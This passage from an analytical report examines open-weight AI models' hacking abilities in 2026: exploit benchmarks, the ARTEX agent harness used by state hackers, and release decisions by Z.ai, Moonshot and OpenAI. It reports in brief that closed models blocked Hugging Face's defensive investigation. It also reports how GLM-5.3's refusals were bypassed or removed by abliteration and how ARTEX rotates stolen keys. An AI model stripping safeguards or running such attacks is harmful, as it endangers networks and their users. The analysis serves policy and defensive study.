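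The attacker also has to work quickly. With six versions in 40 days, each was current for just under a week. If the next version contained the fix, an exploit finished in 12 to 48 hours would have worked for roughly five or six days, and for longer against anyone who put off restarting the browser. With the 19-day gap that Xiao and colleagues measured earlier in the year, it would have worked for about 17 or 18 days. Faster releases evidently help, but they can't close the gap as long as the fix appears in public first.

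Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed, although Epoch spent around $100,000 on them too. GLM-5.3 had built complete exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 12 per cent of its attempts on ExploitBench, but that success did not extend to the whole browser. Ament and colleagues warn against relying on this failure, because better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. With an expert's guidance, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash had already built a working Chrome exploit in Anthropic's test.

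Epoch called the Firefox tests a security exercise, and no company that hosted the model, including Z.ai, refused or blocked them while they were running. GLM-5.3's refusals are weak in any case. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own models with safeguards on.

### Searches for unknown flaws

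Before publishing the weights, Z.ai promoted GLM-5.3 as a tool for defenders. According to Baptista and Chen, the company argued that advanced cyber-defence tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not only to customers of a few closed-model companies. It cited a scan that found 2,436 potential vulnerabilities in 269 projects.

A search found no published count of how many of these the projects' maintainers have confirmed, and earlier results suggest very different numbers. CyberGym's 759 crashes yielded 9 confirmed zero-days, a rate that would give about 29 in Z.ai's list. In the harness study by Galea Curmi and Wilde, reviewers confirmed 72 per cent of the security reports from the older GLM-5.1 when it had a detailed prompt, which would give about 1,750. Neither rate is a good guide to Z.ai's list, because crashes often share a cause and reports often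 repeat each other. Until someone publishes the confirmed number, the scan shows that GLM-5.3 can generate many leads but gives little indication of how many are real.

Confirmed flaws also differ in how useful they are to an attacker. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the file-transfer tool curl, says AI models tend to find exotic bugs that are hard to exploit (Reuters, *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*).

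There is better evidence that GLM-5.3 can find serious flaws when an expert works with it. Kumari describes a session in which Anthropic's researchers had the model search a browser's JavaScript engine. It found several unknown vulnerabilities and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on a visitor's computer. The researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless drivers, graphics drivers and network device software. They did all of this work on isolated systems.

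### Recorded misuse

Most documented criminal use of AI has so far involved closed models, according to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Its examples include Anthropic's June 2026 analysis of people using models to write malware and steal passwords, and OpenAI's July report on a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT. In May, Google described criminals preparing a mass attack with a zero-day exploit they had probably developed with AI's help.

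The first two reports come from companies that can see how people use their models. CBS News reported a similar case in biology, in which Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts. Developers of open-weight models can't see how people use their models privately.

The number of known cases is therefore a poor measure of how often attackers use each kind of model. If closed-model companies noticed one case of misuse in ten, and investigators noticed one in a thousand on private copies of open-weight models, equal amounts of misuse would produce a hundred known cases involving closed models for every one involving an open-weight model. The real detection rates are unknown, so the record is consistent with either very little or a great deal of misuse of open-weight models.

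The most widely reported attacks of autumn 2026 involved ARTEX, a harness rather than a model. A Chinese engineer published it on GitHub on 26 July for authorised security tests. The operator defines the target, one agent plans short tasks, and others carry them out with standard hacking tools and record what they learn. The engineer withdrew the code in October, but copies had already spread. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* cites an analysis that counted more than 130 variants.

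In late November Microsoft named six groups that had added ARTEX to their tools, including groups it links to China and North Korea. The best-documented user is Storm-0940, which Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state. Between 10 and 14 October the group tried passwords on 327 accounts at eight organisations and failed more than 151,000 times. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* reports Microsoft as saying that most of the group's targeting failed. But in several cases the group went from choosing a target to privileged access in less than three hours. Microsoft also blames the group for breaking into the backup service of ConnectWise, a software supplier.

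ARTEX works with almost any language model, including open-weight models altered to remove refusals. According to Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026), this means that no single provider's safeguards limit it and no single company can see all of its activity. This compatibility doesn't show which models the attackers chose.

The few clues about which models attackers chose point mostly to hosted ones. Kiến Thức's *Hacker dùng AI miễn phí nhắm vào ngân hàng Đông Nam Á* reports that the security company CrowdStrike linked an attack on South Korean financial institutions to ARTEX running with Claude. ARTEX can also switch automatically to another provider or access key when one reaches its usage limit, according to @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖*.

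Amazon set up decoys that imitated the interfaces of popular language models. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* reports that in the most significant campaign Amazon recorded, attackers used ARTEX to steal keys to AI models, then used the stolen access to find more keys. Attackers who could run a good model privately would have less reason to steal keys. However, running a large model takes expensive hardware, and a stolen key may also give access to an open-weight model on someone else's servers.

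These attacks needed no new exploits. Microsoft found that ARTEX relies on familiar techniques, such as guessing weak passwords and reading keys that people have left in public code. In one case, an agent went from searching GitHub for such keys to taking data from a company's online key store in five minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). AISI's simulated company network tests skills closer to these than ExploitBench does. A threshold based on zero-days would miss models that might be able to run such attacks, such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which built no complete browser exploits in the joint government test.

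The attacks are also easy to notice. ARTEX sends bursts of varied requests at machine speed and by default does nothing to hide them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in November that such tools "trade stealth for speed", though it expects later ones may be quieter. This supports the view that needing many attempts is a handicap against a live network, at least if its owner reads the logs. Many organisations don't read their logs, and they are in a worse position because the attacker now pays very little for each additional target.

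### Black October

In the third week of October 2026, several serious software flaws became public, and security workers began calling the month "Black October". The most important were two vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70 per cent of websites. Together named PHP2Shell, they could let an outsider take control of a web server. GitLab, a platform for developing software, fixed a flaw with the highest possible severity rating in the same week, and Oracle fixed a serious one in Java.

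AI played a large part in the discoveries. Sundararajan's *Black October* reports that the AI firm Calif found the PHP flaws with OpenAI's most advanced models, and that Google's security company Wiz found them with in-house models. Researchers had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible but could not make one work. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84* adds that Microsoft's largest-ever update fixed more than 1,400 flaws, many apparently found with Claude's help. None of these accounts links a discovery to an open-weight model.

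Open-weight models could have been used afterwards, when attackers tried to exploit the flaws. The PHP developers announced the problem about 18 hours before the fix was due, so that website owners could prepare. According to Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?*, someone then accidentally released a demonstration video, and other people used AI to work out the flaw from it. A security company also published its version of the fix six hours early. Cloudflare later detected millions of attempts to exploit the flaws. It is not publicly known which models, if any, the attackers used.

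A rise in disclosures is weak evidence of a rise in damage. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* notes that the incidents people grouped together differed greatly, and that a newly disclosed vulnerability does not mean an attack has taken place. The experts who spoke to Reuters agreed that defenders have less time but disagreed about whether attackers would benefit much. Some of the visible disruption in the PHP case was precautionary, because several European governments took websites offline until they could repair them.

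### Defensive use

The best-known case of using open-weight models for defence is still Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. The closed models Claude Opus and Fable had blocked Hugging Face's work.

In Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*, Philip Rathle, the chief technology officer of the database company Neo4j, gives a slightly different reason for Hugging Face's choice. He says the company could not get access to sufficiently capable frontier models. Both explanations can be true, because companies with closed models reserve their least restricted versions for approved customers. A defender who has not applied for approval before an emergency may not have time to during one, but a public model is available immediately.

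Closed models have a much larger record of defensive use. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview through Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That is Anthropic's own figure, and it doesn't show how many of the flaws were repaired on users' machines. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can also benefit defenders, but argue that its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do.

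### Would an open-weight Mythos have been tolerable?

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if someone had released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. His reason was that GLM-5.3 had since reached the same level, and there was little public sign of change more than a month after its weights came out. He expected more security incidents but thought they would be a faster continuation of existing trends. He said people who warned of an unprecedented disaster had made a testable prediction that was on course to fail.

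Three weeks of bad news led Lambert (2026) to revisit his argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October. He largely stands by it but admits he is nervous about it and is not a security expert. He concedes that "fine" was a poor word for an expensive and forced change in how the industry maintains its software. Epoch's Firefox attack does not change his mind, because finding an exploit is only one stage of an attack and the attacker must still plant a website. He also thinks open models provide some balance by helping defenders.

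Lambert cited the warnings he was answering. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic wrote that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security could be severe if such abilities spread. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected chaos, with new exploits for almost all software, and Lambert considers this warning more reasonable.

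Joshua Saxe, who founded the Meta team that tested models for hacking ability, worries more about GLM-5.2 than about the more capable Mythos. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argues that no single task holds back most cybercrime, so an unmonitored agent that helps a little with many tasks could change it more than one that excels at exploits. He imagines criminals doing something else while teams of agents they manage break into networks. In ChinaTalk's interview *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, he says he expects governments to train open-weight models further for attack, but that AI has so far favoured defenders.

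By late November nothing on the scale of Wiblin's disaster had been recorded, which counts in Lambert's favour. But GLM-5.3's release is an imperfect test of his claim about April. Its weights were published nearly five months after Mythos Preview was announced, and defenders used that time to find thousands of flaws. An open-weight Mythos in April would have reached attackers and defenders on the same day. GLM-5.3 may also be a weaker model. It matches Mythos Preview at building browser exploits, but on Barry's broader index it is six to seven months behind the closed frontier, level with models from before Mythos.

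Lambert's argument also relies on a lack of public evidence, but private use of open-weight models leaves little such evidence. He wrote his first version before Microsoft's reports on ARTEX. The attacks in those reports are closer to Saxe's prediction about agents doing many ordinary tasks than to Mowshowitz's about new exploits. They have been serious for some victims but have not brought down the services that most people depend on. It is still unknown whether open-weight models contributed, so the attacks can't settle the dispute. Finding a modified open-weight model on a seized server would be much stronger evidence than another month of news reports.

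### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

Tests of models alone can't show how much a model helps a person. Hong and colleagues measured this in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They divided 153 novices into two groups and asked them to carry out laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps of producing a virus from its genetic material. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the central tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet group.

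Besides the knowledge measured by written tests, laboratory work requires a beginner to handle the materials correctly, notice when something has gone wrong and describe the problem well enough for the model to help. A reader of the benchmarks alone might have expected the AI group to do much better, because the models of that period did very well on written tests. OpenAI's o3, for example, had beaten human experts on long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat.

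But the trial can't rule out a useful amount of help. Its percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI having either doubled or halved the success rate. To detect a doubling from 6.6 per cent with the usual level of confidence, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had.

The intermediate results were slightly more favourable to AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Their result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists, but it is weaker evidence about the considerably more capable models of late 2026, including open-weight ones.

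A search found no comparable trial for hacking. The closest evidence comes from reports from the field. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, claims that ARTEX has let criminals with few resources carry out complex attacks, but nobody knows what those criminals would have managed without it.

The biology result is also weak evidence about what a hacking trial would find. A novice in a laboratory has to do the physical work, but a model with a harness can carry out a software attack itself, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox after a single instruction. Because the person matters less in hacking, a benchmark that tests the model with good tools may predict real attacks better than a written biology test predicts laboratory work. A trial could check this by giving one group of novices an open-weight model and a public harness, giving another group only conventional hacking tools,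 and comparing how many in each group break into a realistic test network.

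## Release decisions and the measurements behind them

A developer must decide whether to publish a model's weights before anyone can see what attackers do with them, so the decision rests largely on tests. OpenAI, Moonshot AI and Z.ai went ahead with all four releases described here. Only OpenAI compared its model with a written capability threshold. As far as their public statements show, the other two companies named no test score that would have made them withhold the weights.

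### gpt-oss and METR's review

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 after concluding that even a version fine-tuned to be dangerous stayed below OpenAI's High level for biology and hacking, and that the release would add little to the risk from existing open-weight models. Before the release, METR and other outside reviewers examined how OpenAI had reached these conclusions. OpenAI gave them an early draft of its study, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on the closed model o4-mini. METR then made 17 recommendations.

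OpenAI asked METR only for recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk, concerned elicitation or additional tests, and could be carried out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account of the review. METR reports that this approval didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published study.

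Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, the test in which a model looks for mistakes in published laboratory protocols. OpenAI's closed model o3, which METR describes as close to the High level, had beaten human experts on three of four biology tests but not on ProtocolQA, which therefore seemed especially important for deciding whether a model was High. METR asked for further checks on the test, and an earlier version turned out to have overstated models' performance. OpenAI reran all the models on the corrected version and added training data more like the test, consisting of protocols into which o3 had inserted mistakes. The fine-tuned gpt-oss still scored below o3.

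OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17 recommendations. METR counted eight, apparently because it considered one of the nine only partly addressed. OpenAI followed five of the seven recommendations on eliciting the model's abilities but only two of the six on additional tests, so it measured fewer kinds of ability than METR had suggested.

OpenAI partly addressed the recommendation to state clear criteria for classifying a model as High. It answered that it weighs test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence together. When METR raised the matter again, the company said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. Pre-registration means fixing a threshold before seeing the results, which prevents a developer from moving it afterwards. But OpenAI did not share the thresholds, its reasons for them or the procedure it had followed, so METR could not check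 any of this.

A higher score on ProtocolQA might have changed the decision, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much higher it would have had to be. A different assumption about the attacker might also have mattered. METR was not asked to consider someone with more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the new weights. Z.ai did something similar a year later when it retrained its own GLM-5.2 and released the result as GLM-5.3.

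Any open-weight model would have difficulty passing a test that allowed unlimited further training. A well-funded company could also start from a different open-weight model, so not all the harm it caused would be due to gpt-oss. OpenAI's limit on the attacker's budget was therefore defensible, but its conclusion applies only to attackers within that budget.

### Kimi K3 and the test before release

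When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, it promised to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American institutes published their joint assessment, which placed the model well behind the leading closed models at hacking. CAISI also reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, according to Forkast (2026).

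The published findings compare Kimi K3 with other models but don't set a capability level above which release would be unsafe. They support different conclusions depending on the baseline. Kimi K3 added little to what the best closed models could do, but it was clearly stronger than GLM-5.2, the open-weight model in the same comparison. The release therefore gave something to attackers who could not get past the closed models' safeguards.

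Separate tests by the security company Irregular had similar results. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes Kimi K3 as substantially more reliable over long sessions than earlier open-weight models. It was better than GLM-5.2 at tracking an attack in progress, interpreting tool output and recovering from failed approaches. In vulnerability research, however, it still did not turn a promising lead into a confirmed effect on security.

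The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that, along with the weights, Moonshot released parts of its infrastructure, including tools for running AI agents at scale. These tools have many legitimate uses, but they also save work for someone who wants to run many attempts at misuse at once.

If the institutes had found that Kimi K3 could reliably build browser exploits, Moonshot would have had a strong reason to delay the release. But delaying would have meant breaking a public promise, and the assessment was published only four days before the deadline. Moonshot may have seen the results earlier, but nothing in the public record shows that the release depended on them. Although the model was behind the frontier, AISI still warned, in a statement quoted by The Decoder, that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and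 irreversible risk of misuse".

### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model's hacking ability had grown faster than expected. The company planned to publish them about two weeks later, after completing security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously given safety publicly as a reason for delaying an open release.

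The delay applied only to the weights. Diario TI's *Z.ai presenta GLM-5.3 y aplaza sus pesos por una revisión de seguridad* (2026) explains that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could use the model from the start. Z.ai could monitor their use and cut off their access. Selected security partners also received access, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the two-week delay as a safety evaluation with these partners.

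Z.ai said it had added three layers of protection: systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is part of the published weights. Anthropic's researchers later used abliteration to weaken the model's refusals, and Kumari reports that the altered version could still do most of its normal tasks. Two weeks spent improving the first two layers would have made Z.ai's own service safer, but not private copies of the model.

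Z.ai released the weights on schedule on 28 August. In a statement reported in ifeng's *GLM-5.3*, it said it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's advanced cyber abilities. The model card, also titled *GLM-5.3*, reports the benchmark scores but no results from that evaluation. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Z.ai found anything serious or changed the model in response. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* reaches the same conclusion.

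The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash came out a day earlier under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and later built a Chrome exploit in Anthropic's test. It is unclear whether the two-week evaluation covered it. Delaying a large model helps less if a smaller model from the same family, with some of the same skills, is already available.

Two weeks is also shorter than the 19 days that the median Firefox fix took to reach users in early 2026. At that pace, a flaw fixed on the day Z.ai announced the model would typically still have been unpatched on users' computers when the weights came out. Z.ai listed more than 2,400 potential flaws and rated over 1,000 of them critical or high severity, according to Axios. Even if only a small share were real, maintainers would have struggled to confirm them, fix them and get the fixes to users within two weeks.

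A test like the one in Epoch AI's later work could have changed the decision. GLM-5.3 built each of its Firefox attacks within two days, so someone with the right test environment could have run that experiment several times during the delay. But building the environment was slow and expensive, so Z.ai would have had to find testers who already had one. A successful attack on a current browser would have been a strong reason to wait at least until Mozilla fixed the flaws involved.

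But Z.ai has not said what result would have led it to wait longer. Diario TI understood that the release depended on a satisfactory review, and without a stated criterion almost any review could count as satisfactory.

KIberblick doubts that publishing the weights helped attackers much. The full model has about 753 billion parameters, and even its most compressed version takes up 217 gigabytes. KIberblick argues that anyone who can pay for the hardware to run it could also have paid about $20 for access to a hosted model. After release, however, no provider can block the user.

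This is a good point about novices, who would probably find a subscription easier than running their own server. It is less convincing for criminals planning a long campaign, because they have the most to lose from a ban and a provider's records could help investigators trace them. The weights also remain available if Z.ai later tightens its service. Publishing the weights of a model that a company already offers as a service therefore adds risk mainly through the loss of monitoring, which matters most for persistent attackers.

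### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the filtered training data

Moonshot tried to limit hacking ability itself in its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. When it announced the model on 24 October 2026, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the training text and reinforcement learning environments while keeping general coding skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the risk-reduction measures.

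Moonshot deserves credit for publishing both numbers, because a single score would not have shown the filter's effect. But the reduction is small, since the filtered model still solves about nine problems for every ten that the unfiltered version solves. Repeated attempts might make up the difference. If each attempt succeeded independently with a probability of 81 per cent, at least one of two attempts would succeed about 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.19² ≈ 0.96). The real gain would be smaller, because the model probably can't solve some problems in any number of attempts.

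Moonshot promised to release Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November and did so. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* dates their appearance on Hugging Face to that day. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release on 5 November.

Moonshot's results on public tests make the filter look even weaker. The table gives the cyber scores, in per cent, from the release results reproduced in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Moonshot gave no scores for the closed models on the internal test, which is listed last.

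| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 74.7 | 54.4 | – | 91.0 | 100 |
| ExploitGym | 20.7 | 15.0 | – | 34.5 | 42.4 |
| xdev-bench-hard (internal) | 81.0 | 57.1 | 85.7 | – | – |

Kimi K3's successor scored 74.7 per cent on ExploitBench despite the filter, more than double the 32.2 per cent that Kimi K3 scored in July. This was close to the 76.2 per cent that the leading US models had averaged in the joint test three and a half months earlier. The scores come from different testers and may not be exactly comparable, but a gain of more than 40 points is too large to dismiss.

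One reason may be that the filtering started too late. IT之家 reports that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 extensive further training across hundreds of fields. Unless Moonshot had also filtered Kimi K3's original training data, leaving cyber data out of the further training would not remove what the model had already learned. In the biology experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, filtering worked on models trained from scratch without the dangerous text.

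General skill is another likely reason. On Agent Arena, which ranks models by how well they perform in real users' sessions, K3.1 Pro ran commands much more reliably than Kimi K3 and rose to first place among open-weight models on that measure. Better tool use also helps with hacking, as gpt-oss's failures suggested.

Whether K3.1 Pro met Moonshot's aim of not extending the "absolute frontier" depends on which models count. If the frontier includes closed models, K3.1 Pro stayed well below it on ExploitBench and ExploitGym. If it includes only open-weight models, the result depends on the test. K3.1 Pro beat GLM-5.3 by 20 points on ExploitBench and by almost 6 on ExploitGym, but on the internal test it scored below the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro would have scored above that DeepSeek model.

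Under the broad reading, Moonshot might therefore have met its aim without the filter, since the unfiltered version could also have been some way behind Opus 5.5 and Astra. Moonshot has not published the unfiltered version's ExploitBench score, which would help settle the question. An aim tied to the strongest closed models also becomes easier to meet whenever Anthropic or OpenAI releases a stronger one.

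The accounts of the release in AsiaOne, IT之家 and Metro Libre don't mention a test of whether fine-tuning restores the missing ability. Moonshot was well placed to run one because it had the unfiltered version for comparison. It could have trained the filtered model on public hacking challenges and measured how much training it took to raise the score from 81.0 to 90.5 per cent. If a few hundred examples had been enough, the filter would have protected against little more than casual misuse. The need for a large training run would have been good evidence that the filtering method works, and other developers could have copied the method.

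The model's size may do more to limit casual misuse than the filter does. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 5.6 terabytes uncompressed and 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, so few people can run it at home. They can still rent servers, and companies that host the model will sell access to it. K3.1 Pro also exceeds the threshold of 2 trillion parameters in China's draft export rules, which were still open for comment when the weights were released.

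### The dispute over restricting release

In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies acknowledged that open-weight models carry "real and distinct risks". According to CBS News, they gave three reasons for responding to these risks without a ban: open models make more people capable of defence, increase transparency, and let others find and repair vulnerabilities.

Amodei's reply disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. The evidence gives some support to each side. Because researchers could train and alter models freely, they could measure how easily refusals can be removed and show that early data filtering holds up better, but the same access lets attackers remove the safeguards.

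The two sides were partly answering different questions. A company could sign a letter against prohibition and still support testing a model before release or delaying a particularly dangerous one. Someone could also doubt that openness helps safety research without supporting a ban.

GLM-5.3 intensified the dispute. On 17 August, while Z.ai was still withholding the weights, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". After Anthropic published its tests of the model in September, the argument shifted to Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) notes that both sides have substantial commercial interests.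 Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models that compete with open ones.

DeepLearning.AI's newsletter suggested in August that the alarm might be greater than the threat warranted, citing Kimi K3's failure to complete any browser exploits. That result was reasonable evidence about Kimi K3, but it did not apply to GLM-5.3, which built complete exploits when Anthropic tested it.

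Some of the case for open weights is unrelated to security. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change calls preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, and ExploitBench scores don't measure that benefit. Someone who values it highly could accept a more dangerous model than someone who cares mainly about cyberattacks, even if they agreed on every measurement. A capability threshold therefore includes a judgement about how much openness is worth, but the company frameworks seldom state it.

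### Between full release and none

Developers have options short of refusing to publish a model, such as letting defenders use it first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing. Z.ai took a similar approach with its launch partners and its "Open Source Shield", a programme that audits open-source projects. Wagner called this a Project Glasswing "with Chinese characteristics" that treats openness as an advantage.

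Anthropic's programme gave defenders 143 days, from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of GLM-5.3's weights. The GLM-5.3 programme gave them 14, from the model's announcement to the release of its weights. The longer period ended when another developer published a comparable model, not on a date Anthropic chose, and its length fits AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. A developer of open-weight models has to set the delay itself and explain it to users who want the weights.

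Early access also helps only those who receive it, which was Z.ai's criticism of closed-model companies. A longer delay with broader access for defenders would address part of this criticism, but it would require more vetting and increase the chance that an attacker gains access. Because the attacker would be using a hosted model, the developer could still revoke that access.

A developer can also restrict the most dangerous functions permanently. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3's most sensitive cyber functions would be available only to verified users through a "trusted access" programme. This can work on Z.ai's own servers, but not for the published weights unless Z.ai removed those functions first, and the later tests by Anthropic and Epoch AI suggest that it didn't. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over how people used or modified the model after release.

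A developer that wants to keep a function restricted has to publish a weaker model and keep the stronger one on its servers. Moonshot attempts this with filtering. The method could work well if the published version were much weaker and stayed weaker after fine-tuning, but Moonshot reports only a small difference before any fine-tuning.

Licences can also restrict how companies use a model. Under GLM-5.3's licence, a company that hosts models for others and earns more than $10 billion a year must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The rule applies only to the largest hosts, which are the most able to monitor their customers, and leaves out the small hosts, where misuse might be easiest. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, from DeepLearning.AI, calls Kimi K3's licence restrictive. K3.1 Pro's licence requires companies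 that sell access to the model and take in more than $20 million a year to sign an agreement with Moonshot, and requires the most widely used products to display the model's name.

These terms mostly protect the developers' business, and a criminal with a private copy can ignore them. Developers could still improve safety by using the terms to require hosts to monitor for attacks, because many attackers will prefer renting access to buying servers. The K3.1 Pro terms that Metro Libre describes contain no such requirement.

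A developer's delay also loses much of its value if another company publishes a similar model in the meantime. Releases now come close together. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Mistral published the weights of Large 4 in the same week that Moonshot published K3.1 Pro. Holding a model back does the most good when that model is clearly better at hacking than every other open-weight model. GLM-5.3 had such a lead in August, scoring 22 points above Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, and K3.1 Pro had one in November on the same benchmark.
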